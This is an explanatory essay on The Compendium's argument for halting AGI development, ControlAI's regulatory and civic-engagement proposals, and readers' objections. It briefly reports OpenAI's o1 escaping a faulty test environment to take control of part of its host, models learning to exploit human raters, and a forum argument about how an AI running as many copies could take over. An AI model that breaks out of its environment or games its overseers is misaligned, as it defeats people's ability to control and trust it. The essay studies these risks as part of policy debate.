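# The Compendium's civic-engagement programme for halting AGI development

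## The Compendium and its case against building AGI

*The Compendium* is an online document about the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in the autumn of 2024 for readers with no knowledge of the field. They argue that a few companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), that nobody knows how to control the more powerful systems that would follow it, and that humanity must therefore stop the race. At the end, they ask ordinary citizens to inform themselves, talk to others and press their elected representatives.

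AGI means AI able to do the intellectual tasks a human can do. In practice, The Compendium counts a system as AGI once it can do every task that a human can do on a computer. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI more capable than all of humanity together. The Compendium uses "Godlike AI" to mean AI so far beyond people that they could neither resist nor steer it.

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues announced The Compendium on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and promised to keep revising it. By 4 November 2024, Leahy was discussing it in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Gus Docker. The announcement lists all five authors without affiliations. Leahy is chief executive of Conjecture, an AI company in London. Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a campaign group that works to prevent superintelligence.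 Alfour advises ControlAI, and Leahy calls its staff his colleagues.

Leahy had the idea for The Compendium and recruited his four co-authors. Arguments about AI risk already existed, he told Docker, but they were scattered across blog posts and interviews, and most were written for specialists, with jargon and philosophical assumptions that lay readers don't need. He also had a political reason. People from the AI safety movement, he said, warn policymakers in Washington that AI could kill everyone, but say no when the policymakers ask whether they should ban it. Leahy thinks this is because part of the movement, including the AI company Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy, wants someone to build AGI, provided the right people do it. He wanted to bring that disagreement into the open, and thought he could because he depends on no one for money. His co-author Miotti, however, leads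 a group that campaigns for the policy the document supports.

### From computing power to extinction

Leahy says that developers grow modern AI systems rather than write them line by line. They feed an enormous quantity of data to a neural network and let an automatic process adjust it until it performs well. He contrasts this with the Oracle database, a piece of conventional software. A former Oracle programmer described it as some 20 million lines of poorly documented code, in which each small change breaks thousands of automatic tests. Software of that kind eventually becomes too tangled for its makers to extend. A neural network is even harder to understand, but it keeps improving when its makers add data and chips.

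Leahy and colleagues conclude from this that resources set the pace of AI progress, and that the companies need no new scientific insight to reach AGI. Two of them have made remarks that qualify this conclusion. In an October 2024 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti pointed out that a better rule for scaling up models had brought large gains with no extra computing power. Leahy suspects that undiscovered algorithms could be many times more efficient than present methods. Better methods could therefore also bring AGI closer, which matters for anyone trying to police a ban.

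Sceptics who doubt how far the trend can go say that machines lack real planning or agency. Leahy replies that such words, once defined precisely, break down into smaller abilities that researchers can measure and that AI keeps getting better at. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI*, a short version of the same case, adds the historical argument that people raised their collective intelligence through tools, groups and methods, all of which AI systems can use too.

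Docker raised self-driving cars as an awkward precedent. At eighteen, he had decided against getting a driving licence because they seemed so close. Leahy answered that people misjudge exponential growth. A quantity that has taken a century to reach 3 units, but doubles every two years, will pass 90 within another ten years. This applies to AI only if its capability doubles at a steady rate, and Miotti says that nobody yet has a measure of intelligence with which to check that.

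The next step in the argument is from AGI to superintelligence. AI research is work that people do on computers, so an AGI could do it. Its owners could copy it onto vast numbers of chips, it would never tire, and whatever one copy learned could be shared with the others at once. Leahy expects superintelligence within six months of the first AGI. Miotti estimated that such advanced systems would arrive three to fifteen years after 2024. He based the lower figure on an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chose the upper one to allow for the possibility that adding computing power becomes less effective.

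Leahy and colleagues do not expect such systems to hate anyone. They compare humanity to the species that humans have driven to extinction while reshaping the planet for their own purposes, and ControlAI compares it to the ants that die when a contractor builds a house. Several early readers complained that the argument relies too heavily on these analogies. The case depends on whether developers could give a superintelligence goals that leave room for people.

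That problem, making AI pursue what people want, is called alignment. Leahy says that once a superintelligence exists, it decides what happens, and human wishes affect the future only if they somehow influence what it does. The authors regard this as a harder version of a problem humanity has never fully solved, making governments and companies serve the public. People would have to work out what they value, reconcile the contradictions and foresee the side effects of acting on those values. ControlAI thinks this would take decades of research and trillions in investment, and puts current spending at a couple of hundred million.

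Leahy thinks companies' current work is of a different kind. The main method in 2024 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Leahy accepts that this makes a better chatbot, but it rewards whatever looks good to the rater, so a model can learn to exploit what the rater doesn't know. He told the Future of Life Institute that step-by-step progress on alignment would be possible in principle if developers stopped after each new system until they understood every part of it, but that they instead take the largest step they think they can get away with.

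The Compendium does not see government filling the gap either. It calls for legally binding rules on developers but found almost none. The existing rules were mostly voluntary, and the companies had heavily influenced them.

### The five groups behind the race

The Compendium devotes a chapter to the people who want AGI, because its authors think money alone cannot explain the race to build it. It sorts these people into five groups, which overlap a good deal.

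Utopists believe that AGI will bring about an ideal world if the right people build it first. Leahy places Anthropic and many people at OpenAI in this group, which he says started the race. Big Tech joined later and now funds most of it. Microsoft backed OpenAI, Amazon backed Anthropic and Google owned DeepMind. He says these corporations want power and care little about utopia. Accelerationists think that technology is good in itself and that nobody should obstruct it. Zealots, a small group, would welcome AI replacing humanity. Leahy names the computer scientist Rich Sutton as one. Opportunists are in AI for the money and would have been selling blockchain a few years earlier.

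Leahy considers the utopists the most dangerous in one respect, since a good enough utopia can justify almost any risk. He sees Big Tech as more ruthless but also more predictable, and so easier to regulate. If AGI were far away, he would prefer Big Tech to be in charge, but he fears that the utopists have persuaded these companies that AGI is close.

This diagnosis explains why The Compendium does not address its appeal to the companies. Leahy blames the structure of the race more than the character of the people in it. A firm that stops alone drops out of the race, and a less careful one takes its place. Anyone who worries enough about extinction to refuse to build AGI leaves the company or never joins, so those who remain are willing to build it. Leahy argues that an executive who sincerely wanted to end the race would go to the president, the newspapers and the unions and ask for help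 in stopping everyone at once.

Executives had gone to governments, as Docker pointed out, but they had asked for help in building AGI safely. Leahy compares them to the tobacco industry, saying they buy time by calling for further study, offering voluntary commitments and trying to write the technical standards themselves. The case for government action doesn't depend on this comparison. Even well-meaning companies would need someone outside the race to impose the same limit on all of them, and only governments, alone or by treaty, can do that. Elected governments attend to what voters raise, so The Compendium turns to citizens.

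The usual objection to halting AGI development is that if the United States stops and China does not, China will get AGI first. By late 2024, some people in the field were urging an "entente" strategy, in which America races to build AGI before China does. Many see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. He argued that if China builds an AGI that nobody can control, everyone dies, and if America races as well, everyone dies slightly sooner, so racing gains nothing.

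His conclusion holds only if an AGI built in a race is practically certain to escape control. Someone who thinks the winner has, say, an even chance of keeping control may still have reason to race against a rival who will not stop. The dispute about China is therefore largely a dispute about alignment, which the two sides would have to settle before they could agree on whether to race.

### What a halt would consist of

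A halt here means a legally enforced stop to building AGI or superintelligence. It does not include a company delaying its own next model or a government setting safety rules for continued development. *The Compendium* argues for a halt but leaves the detail to *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan ControlAI published a few weeks earlier.

The plan has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second adds international bodies so that rivalry between states does not undo the national measures. In the third, scientists develop a theory of intelligence and ways of measuring it, and engineers use them to build powerful AI that stays under human control. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the 20-year figure is mainly meant to make the drafters check whether any set of measures would really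 hold that long. He also thinks new institutions and a new science need about that much time.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's short brief for policymakers, proposes putting the first phase into law. A national regulator would enforce four prohibitions, including one on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Another would cover AI that breaks out of the environment in which its developer runs it. Miotti's example is OpenAI's model o1. In a 2024 test, o1 was given a faulty computer security puzzle, gained control of part of the system hosting the puzzle, and solved it from there. The regulator would also ban "unbounded" AI, meaning any system whose developer cannot show in advance that it will not use dangerous capabilities. DeepMind's AlphaFold would easily meet this requirement because it only predicts the structures of proteins.

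The fourth prohibition, on AI that improves other AI, is the hardest to define. ControlAI limits it to "found systems", its term for programs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by humans. A reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The objection is fair about the definition, but the ban would apply to using such systems to develop others and would leave most everyday uses alone. Miotti would forbid a company from using GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5, but would let it use an AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5. The ordinary use of AI by the companies' own engineers, already common in 2024, falls between those cases, and he would leave the courts to decide exactly where the line is.

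Licences would back up the prohibitions. A developer would need one to train any model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 of these operations per second, roughly what a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2024 could do at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations take 10^8 seconds, so a data centre too small to need a licence would have to run at full speed for more than three years to train a model at the threshold. Miotti calls this kind of delay "breakout time", a term from nuclear arms control. Applications that build on an approved model would need a further licence. If anyone broke the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw licences, delete the AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

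Another reader of the plan said its main weakness is that limits on computing power do not account for better algorithms. ControlAI's answer is to add a second trigger. Testers would give AI systems the same tasks as human remote workers, and any system that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed the computing threshold, however little computing it had used. This would help with models that developers submit for testing, but would do less about someone who finds an efficient method and keeps it secret.

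Miotti models his international proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. A similar body would monitor large stocks of AI chips and check that countries enforce the rules, and countries that cheated would face sanctions. To give states a reason to join, a joint laboratory would do advanced research under tight security and share whatever proved safe. Miotti (2026) was still pressing for such an agreement that June in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

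Most AI development would continue under these rules. Miotti expects that AI would transform education and automate most human labour even without superintelligence. He focuses on superintelligence, while Leahy says that no private corporation should build AGI, at least for the foreseeable future. In practice the two positions are close. If superintelligence follows AGI within six months, a ban that takes effect only at superintelligence comes too late. The comparison with remote workers would also stop development at about the point where AGI begins.

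None of this commits Leahy to a permanent ban. When Docker asked whether humanity should ever build AGI, he answered that the choice was not his to make. He thinks humanity should decide democratically, and that building AGI first, and so deciding for everyone else, is close to evil. A halt would also decide for everyone, but later voters could reverse it, whereas nobody could reverse the decision to build a superintelligence if The Compendium's account of it is right.

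## What the authors ask citizens to do and how it should lead to a halt

In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues call for global governance mature enough to develop technology carefully and justly. They admit that humanity is far from this and ask readers to help. They group their requests under civics, communications and coordination. The list is mainly for people new to the subject, and early readers summed it up as posting on Twitter, talking to friends and family, and perhaps making a website. One reader noticed that nearly all of it happens outside government. The authors invite people who know the field well to get in touch if they want to do more.

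Leahy gave a fuller version of this advice in the last few minutes of his November 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Addressing listeners who already accept that AGI could kill everyone, he said they tend to feel that a problem this large calls for an equally large response, so they think they should drop everything, yell at their friends and make the cause their identity. He advised against this, saying that most people who try it burn out and then help nobody, and asked for an hour or two a week instead.

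He suggests that listeners start with an empty document and write down what they want the future to look like, what stands in the way, what they are unsure about and whom they could ask. An hour is enough. After that, they might have a weekly call with someone, or email their questions to Leahy or another person in the field. He says many well-known people are nice about answering. He also wants listeners to talk to their friends, raise the subject on social media and look for others nearby who are interested.

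He recommends that citizens send politicians a polite message saying they are worried, asking what the politician is doing about the problem, and attaching The Compendium. Citizens can also offer to explain it in person, or to send a friend who works at an AI company.

ControlAI's *Ways to take action*, an early guide for supporters that lists The Compendium as core reading, gives more practical detail. ControlAI advises people to write to their own representatives and to members of science and technology committees, as well as to the staff of both, who are often easier to reach and have a good deal of influence. It suggests that they mention relevant bills or votes, state what they want done and explain why AI safety matters to their community. It asks anyone who signs a petition to share it with professional contacts and give their reasons for signing. ControlAI also wants supporters to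 approach professional associations, universities and industry groups, contact filmmakers who have shown an interest in AI, and offer journalists a local angle.

ControlAI's *How You Can Help*, a later version of the advice, asks for much less time. The group's online tool lets people email, write to or phone a legislator in one to three minutes. A service called MicroCommit supplies one small task for people with only five minutes a week.

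### Small tasks and the missing explanation

The first version of The Compendium did not include a full theory of change, or explanation of how these actions would together prevent extinction. The authors had drafted a section on this but cut it at the last minute. One of them told a reader that they had not managed to explain it well enough before their deadline.

In his interview, Leahy describes most of the steps from citizen action to a halt. Many officials have never heard the argument, so citizens explain it to them and keep raising it. As more people bring up the subject, politicians can discuss it without looking odd. They then find allies in other parts of society, and governments eventually become willing to forbid AGI.

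Some readers thought the actions too small for the danger. Leahy answers that large institutions run on small, dull tasks. He says the United States government, which may be the most powerful entity in the world, consists mostly of bureaucracy, petty politics, writing things down and long meetings. Programming, similarly, involves very few brilliant new algorithms and is mostly connecting to a web server or copying other people's code.

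This is a good reply to anyone who thinks emails are too small a response to the problem, but it does not show that these particular emails will achieve anything together. A government's small tasks produce a result because departments and budgets organise them, and a programmer's do because the program has a design. A hundred people who each write a plan in their own document have no such organisation unless someone provides it. ControlAI provides some through its templates and weekly tasks.

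### Officials who have not heard the argument

Leahy says it is shocking how many policymakers, and even billionaires, have never heard the case for extinction risk. Some have considered it and rejected it, but in his experience most have never considered it because nobody patiently explained it to them. He remembers one politician who asked him a complicated question and was astonished to get a real answer. He thinks the man was grateful to meet someone who wasn't trying to sell him anything or make him do anything.

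More than a year later, Alfour (2026) still argued in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most laypeople and policymakers have not heard of AGI, superintelligence, the extinction risk or what it would take to prevent superintelligence. He complained that most AI policy organisations act as if the difficulty were persuading people, and so care too much about looking respectable. Because he saw the problem as a lack of awareness, he designed ControlAI's 2025 Direct Institutional Plan to inform lawmakers and ask each to take a public stance.

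If he and Leahy are right, progress should be fairly easy, since it is easier to tell people something new than to change their minds. But they assume that most people who hear the case will accept it. Leahy's evidence is that politicians thanked him, but they could have been grateful for the explanation without agreeing with it. The politicians he met had also set aside an hour for the subject, so they were probably more open to it than their colleagues. As the argument becomes better known, fewer of the people who still don't act will be those who haven't heard it, and campaigners will have to do more persuading.

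### Attention and the man who sent weekly emails

Leahy argues that attention is now scarcer than information. Politicians could read about AI risk at any time, but they have to decide to, and they have far more demands on their time than they can meet. He therefore thinks citizens should help politicians, influencers and their own friends notice what matters. He calls such people "connector nodes" because what they learn spreads to many others. He considers carrying information around a society real work, and told Docker that their ancestors would have recognised a podcaster as a kind of messenger.

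Leahy gives the example of a man he knows who emails all his senators and representatives a summary of the week's AI news. The man had no prior contact with them, but some were glad to get the summaries and had questions, and he has had three meetings as a result. Leahy would like two people in every state to do the same.

Two writers in each of 50 states makes 100, and if each also secured three meetings, there would be 300 meetings. At one or two hours a week each, the writers would together spend 100 to 200 hours a week. That is the work of two and a half to five full-time employees, and few lobbying campaigns could reach so many offices with so little labour.

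One success cannot support that estimate. Leahy does not say how long the man had been writing, how many offices he wrote to, or whether he met the politicians themselves or their staff. Leahy also probably heard about him because the emails worked. If nine other people had tried the same thing and got no meetings, the average would be 0.3 meetings per writer, and 100 writers could expect 30 meetings.

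The rate could also change as more people joined in. Two writers in the same state would have the same US senators and might compete for the same meetings. A helpful weekly summary that stands out when one constituent sends it becomes a nuisance when twenty do. But a second letter may also convince an office that the first writer is not alone. Nobody can tell from a single case which effect is larger, and getting a meeting is still far from securing a vote.

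### Making the subject normal

Leahy says that politicians who keep talking about something weird lose their jobs, but that once everyone keeps emailing them about it, they can safely talk and think about it. He is describing a shift in the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can voice without seeming extreme.

The number of people who take part matters more here than it did for the man with the weekly summary, who got his meetings by being unusually useful. Legislators' staff learn that a subject has become normal from how many people raise it. ControlAI offers British supporters a tool that generates, in less than a minute, an email asking their member of Parliament to sign its campaign statement. Such a tool can produce a lot of letters, but staff know that a letter that took a minute to send is weak evidence of how much the sender cares. ControlAI's advice to include a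 personal story would help, but following it takes longer and fewer people will do it.

ControlAI has also approached politicians directly to try to make the subject normal for them to discuss. According to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, it began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking them to support a campaign statement. The aim was to build common knowledge, which means that each lawmaker knows about the risk and knows that the others know. A public list of supporters helps because a hesitant member can see that colleagues have already spoken up.

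Alfour, who is impatient with worries about the Overton window, and Leahy may both be right, although their accounts seem to conflict. Politicians may be more willing to discuss extinction than their advisers think, but each may still be waiting for someone else to raise it first.

Public pressure also requires that enough people care and keep writing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners talked more about existential risk. The essay accepts that extinction arguments have worked on parliamentarians but calls them the wrong way to build public pressure.

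*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper written with the same foundation, suggests why. People avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and see no connection between an extinction story and their own lives. They become more concerned when the message is about nearer harms, such as losing work.

The survey makes it harder to assume that more talk of extinction will bring more concern, though it does not show that such talk caused the fall, since much else about AI changed in those two years. This is a bigger problem for changing what politicians can say than for informing them, because a few hundred persistent writers could do much of the informing even if most of the public stayed indifferent.

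### Building a coalition

Leahy expects that once politicians can discuss the risk, they will ask better questions and look for people to work with. He wants a large coalition to be ready for them, including unions, faith groups, academics and charities as well as people from technology. He says AI will affect everyone's job, family and church, and he most wants to recruit listeners with no technical background.

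ControlAI gives two reasons to think such a coalition is possible. Nobody wants humanity to go extinct, so the issue can unite people across parties and countries. And the people racing to build AGI are a tiny minority who are putting everyone else at risk.

Both are close to true, even allowing for Leahy's few "zealots". But people who all want to survive can still disagree about whether AGI threatens their survival, and anyone who thinks it is no threat has no reason to support a halt. The few people in the race are also stronger than their number suggests, because they have the money of the largest technology companies and work on AGI all day, while Leahy is asking their opponents for an hour or two a week.

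Many people are already angry about AI for other reasons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces this anger to feelings of unfairness and demoralisation. AI safety advocates have long kept their discussions among researchers, executives and the policymakers those people can reach. The article argues that advocates may have to give up some control of their message to benefit from the wider anger.

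A union that joins the coalition to protect its members' jobs might settle for retraining money or limits on automation and then leave, which could keep the coalition from halting AGI development. The halt Miotti proposes also wouldn't protect those jobs, since it would still allow AI to automate most jobs. The coalition would need a demand that serves both groups, such as a stop to AGI together with protection for workers, but neither Leahy nor ControlAI proposes one in this advice.

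### From concern to a ban

A politician who worries about extinction may still prefer something milder than a halt, and will also hear from AI companies offering milder measures. Leahy complains about advocates who won't ask for a ban, but in the message he suggests sending, citizens ask only what the politician is doing about the problem. ControlAI is clearer in its later advice, where it tells supporters that the goal is to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

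Voters may want a ban and still not get one. Leahy thinks the basic problem of statecraft is how to connect what citizens want with what the state does. He finds it crazy that countries still run on constitutions and philosophies from the time of Montesquieu, two centuries before game theory. He believes people could build much better institutions, but his programme has to work through the present ones.

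The programme also has to work quickly. Leahy put the deadline at "the next couple of years", but gave no estimate of how many letters or meetings a halt would take. In the discussion of *A path to human autonomy*, one participant called most proposals of this sort unrealistic because public debate and government decisions are so inefficient. The participant thought the American government might well nationalise the AGI companies, but probably not until they had built human-level AGI or come close to it. If Leahy is right about how soon superintelligence would follow, a government that waited that long would have very little time to use its new powers.

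Even a law would not fully guarantee a halt, because someone might find an efficient way to build AGI. Leahy told Docker that a dedicated group of hackers with a few consumer graphics cards, some MacBooks and Meta's Llama 3 model could already build AGI if they got very lucky, though he thinks a huge training run at one of the big companies is more likely to produce it.

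## Objections from readers and the authors' replies

When Leahy and colleagues announced The Compendium, they asked readers to say where the argument lost them. Most of the criticism came on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. The Effective Altruism Forum, for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, had only one comment, about a confusing unit in a footnote. On the Alignment Forum, readers mostly corrected facts. One noticed that The Compendium compared the electricity used in training AI to that used by 1,000 American homes, when a large cluster of chips draws as much power as 121,000 homes. The authors promised to check the figure and fixed several other mistakes. Other readers, mainly on LessWrong, questioned the call to action.

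### Small tasks for people ready to do more

LessWrong commenter Akash was glad that The Compendium told people what to do. Akash said that some people in AI safety admit that company safety policies and tests are not enough, but stick with them because they see no alternative except despair. However, the alternative The Compendium offered seemed too small to Akash. If this is the most important issue in the world and nearly everyone else has the wrong approach, Akash asked, should a researcher really leave a good job for a few posts and conversations?

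Akash believed that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had recently achieved far more by talking to the public and governments than by doing research. Akash could also think of about ten less famous people who had left technical work in the past year to explain AI to policymakers, and thought most of them were now more useful. These ten are better models for an ordinary researcher, since governments listen to Hinton and Bengio largely because of their earlier research. But Akash did not say what the ten had accomplished.

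One of the five authors replied that the next version should suggest bigger projects for people who know the field, as well as advice for newcomers. Akash had also asked about jobs in government, such as those at the American and British AI safety institutes. The author called such work good and necessary, but was giving a personal view because the other four had different views on governance. Their lack of a shared position is awkward for a programme that relies on governments to act. A reader who glanced at The Compendium in 2026 thought it obviously needed updating.

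### Whether people have heard the case and rejected it

Another LessWrong reader thought that bigger projects would fail too. This reader argued that people don't talk about alignment because they find the subject unconvincing, and that better writing and a nicer format won't change that. The reader also said that fewer than a dozen people came to protests by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and that the language of LessWrong repels the large political groups whose support a halt would need. The reader accepted that people will read long essays on similar themes, since Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a fairly large audience with one that year, but thought The Compendium added nothing new.

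Alfour's later claim that most people have never heard the case directly contradicts this. Protest turnout has been tiny, but it cannot settle the matter, because people stay at home both when they have never heard an argument and when they have heard it and disagree. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that PauseAI's largest protest so far, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A month later, Transformer put the crowd at a San Francisco march against the AI race at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

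A third reader reported that friends and relatives outside the field were mainly surprised when they first heard that AGI might kill everyone. They assumed that AGI would be cooperative and ethical, much like a person, and wanted a special reason to think otherwise. The reader advised the authors to admit early on that the claim sounds crazy and promise to explain it. One author answered that such hedging makes writers sound more uncertain and defensive than they want to. But the reader had not asked them to sound uncertain, and a writer can admit that a claim sounds strange while still being sure of it.

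### The missing argument for extinction

Several readers could not find the promised explanation. One, who had read the first section and skimmed the rest, saw no detailed argument that godlike AI would cause extinction, only the comparison with species that humans have wiped out. This reader thought a sceptic could finish the document, consider it a nice story and not change their mind. The reader also believed that no convincing detailed argument existed anywhere, and suggested that the authors warn people in the summary not to expect one.

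Another reader pointed to a gap in the argument between two chapters. The chapter on catastrophe ends by asking why godlike AI would not care about humans. The next chapter explains why alignment is hard, but developers might partly solve a hard problem. Chatbots already know a good deal about human values and mostly act as if they share them. The authors would need to show why a small remaining difference in values becomes deadly as the AI grows more powerful.

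Another reader thought the comparison with extinct species could also support the opposite conclusion, because as humans became more capable, they created nature reserves and started trying to bring back the mammoth. This reader thought the authors should make the more defensible claim that superintelligence would take power away from people and might have reasons to kill them, since nobody can prove, or should have to prove, that it certainly would kill them.

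Another critic asked why a powerful AI could not have controls for a human operator, as a plane does. The critic pointed out that one small person can drive an enormous truck, and that most armies obey civilian governments they could overthrow. Others on the forum replied that a general needs thousands of subordinates to go along with a coup, any of whom may report him, whereas an AI could run as millions of copies with the same values. This reply explains how an AI could take over, but it doesn't answer the critic's other question of why an AI would want to.

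Leahy and colleagues accepted that this part was thin. They had heard the complaint from several people, much more often from very technical readers than from others, and said they were improving the arguments. Because they wrote for non-technical readers, the gap may not have lost them many recruits, but it could hurt them more later, when a politician who receives a letter about extinction asks a technical adviser whether it is true. A citizen who thinks extinction is merely possible already has good reason to ask what the government is doing about it, but a legal halt needs a stronger case because it would mean giving up a great deal.

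### Evil, evolution and fitting the message to the audience

Leahy wants The Compendium attached to a polite message to politicians, but its prologue is less polite. After the saying about good people doing nothing, it warns, "If you do nothing, evil triumphs, and that's it." A reader on the Alignment Forum objected that this makes AI developers sound as if they mean to cause harm, which seemed false to the reader, and that people might conclude the authors don't understand the situation and stop reading. The reader also suggested replacing "hateful" with "indifferent" in a phrase about machines of hateful competition. Leahy and colleagues replied that they had deliberately made the prologue more adversarial than the rest and would wait to see whether it put people off.

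The reader has the stronger argument here. The authors blame indifferent machines and the structure of the race to AGI more than anyone's malice. Leahy does call being first to build AGI close to evil, but someone who has read only the prologue won't know why.

Heated language came to matter more in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction risk and reportedly posted in PauseAI's chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer, discussing the AI safety movement as a whole, argued that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism had led to less violence than one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. Writing letters for an hour or two a week is one such outlet.

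The longest argument about tone began over the sentence that opened The Compendium's introduction, "A few million years ago, something very strange happened". It led up to the point that a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's gave humans far more than three times the impact. A reader warned that this would turn away the roughly 40% of Americans who reject evolution, along with any leaders who need their goodwill. The authors could make the same point without that sentence.

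Someone replied that evolution is true and that chasing popularity in this way makes for bad communication. Arguments invented to suit an audience have no connection with the reasons that convinced anyone who studied the problem. People notice this, rightly dismiss the arguments, and become harder to reach.

A defender of tailored messages agreed that writers should not invent arguments, but thought there were enough true ones that a writer could leave some out. They asked whether someone trying to convince a particular creationist that AGI is dangerous would first have to talk that person out of creationism. The defender proposed several compendiums, perhaps one for Democrats and one for Republicans, or a single one written with the biases of both in mind.

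The opponent guessed that you would not have to, but still preferred to explain things in whatever way came naturally and let readers adapt the explanation, as a creationist can follow an analogy with evolution without accepting it as history. The defender answered that most people won't make the effort, because they get a hundred credible-looking messages a week. They will rely on commentators they trust to interpret an explanation for them, and the more interpreting it needs, the more the commentators can get wrong.

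A reader who used to be a creationist thought both sides had overrated the importance of the sentence mentioning evolution. The reader argued that cutting it would hardly help, because most religious conservatives deny that human extinction is possible, and that other groups were better placed to approach them. PauseAI's American branch had already begun talking to religious organisations. Leahy wants faith groups in his coalition, so someone has to write for them. Another group could do that, but a citizen who follows his advice to attach The Compendium will send faith groups the same document as everyone else.

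### Oversight, or a later stop

Some readers accepted that AI was dangerous but still thought a halt was the wrong demand. The Compendium compares people checking the research of advanced AI to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. One reader thought it more likely that smart scientists would review the work of somewhat smarter ones, who would have to reveal all their thinking as they worked and pass tests in extreme situations. This reader thought that, with competent management, oversight and careful scaling had a decent chance of keeping AI reasonably aligned.

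Another reader expected godlike AI to be catastrophic unless someone solved a very hard version of alignment, but was more hopeful about superintelligence and still more hopeful about AGI. The reader thought humanity might build AGI but refuse to go all the way to godlike AI without very strong assurances. The reader agreed that a rapid jump from AGI to superintelligence would be very dangerous, so anyone who built AGI would need plenty of time afterwards. Trying to gain that time by staying ahead of China would mean a race, and the reader felt that The Compendium did little to settle whether there was a workable alternative.

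Both positions depend on how quickly AI improves after AGI. If it improves gradually, reviewers can keep up with scientists who get a little smarter each year, and governments can debate when to stop. There would be little time for either if Leahy's six-month estimate is right.

Stopping later also requires people to agree that it is time to stop. The Compendium argues that they will not, because people redefine "real AI" each time AI passes a milestone. The second reader would have believed this before ChatGPT, but thought that by late 2024 the American government was taking AI's capabilities almost seriously enough. However, a government can take these capabilities seriously and still want to increase them.

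The same reader defended the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic, which The Compendium calls reactive. These policies define dangerous levels of capability, and the safeguards each will require, before any model reaches them. This answers the charge that companies wait for harm, but not the complaint that they can rewrite the policies and no government enforces them. The reader agreed that the lack of enforcement was bad, but thought a responsible company should revise its policy as it learns.

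In 2026, a reader of Alfour's essay objected that a halt is hard to be enthusiastic about. The reader thought it was probably the least bad course, but that enforcing it would require controls on hardware, software and perhaps private life, at a time when governments already seemed too eager to control the internet. This is a problem for a programme that depends on volunteers, because people rarely volunteer for a lesser evil.

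### Extinction or harms that people already feel

By 2026, campaigners were arguing over whether to open with the risk of extinction. The dispute applies to The Compendium's programme because the programme asks citizens to tell others that AGI could kill everyone, though the writers involved discuss the general approach and not The Compendium itself.

The best evidence against opening with extinction comes from a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by the research group Social Change Lab. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that participants read about different harms from AI and were then assessed on their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms ranked highest at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Participants were also more willing to act if the harm was happening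 now and affected people they felt responsible for. Extinction does badly on the last point because there is nobody to rescue if everybody dies.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some were willing to do more than answer questions. But that figure covers everyone in the trial and does not show which harm prompted the most signatures. The result also may not apply in America. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included experiments in both countries, but the essay identified no representative American study.

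Events in America do fit the British result. While PauseAI was gathering its 300 people in London, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres.

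Many people who would join a campaign about AI's present harms don't want to campaign about extinction. One reader of the essay would join a movement against harms that are plainly visible now, but thought the extinction risk massively overblown and feared that a movement built on it would help AI companies with their marketing. A campaign that recruits such people grows, but few of them will ask for a halt.

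The essay replies that narrow causes can lead to broad laws. After a British teenager, Molly Russell, died and a coroner partly blamed online content, public anger about children's safety helped produce the Online Safety Act, which ministers have kept extending. Rules on AI companions or biased hiring could likewise create systems for testing AI and reporting incidents that could later be used for more dangerous models. The essay describes this as its least proven claim. Even if it is right, testing and reporting would not by themselves halt AGI development.

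Local campaigns also do not automatically combine into a larger movement. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes how activists rallied around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. It found that such protests had stayed scattered, while the climate movement had turned separate concerns into a global cause.

Campaigners can at least talk about both catastrophic and immediate harms. The essay cites experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, in which Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The two concerns compete more within a coalition, which has to decide what to demand.

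Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement would try to satisfy everyone and end up dropping extinction risk. He said it could also damage the credibility of the safety community's experts and the public's vague support for regulation, which he considers the community's main assets. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called this argument a kind of anti-politics. He said Congress will act on AI anyway, and the organised groups that turn up will shape what it does. Extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group the Seismic Foundation polled, so people who want it on the agenda at all may need allies.

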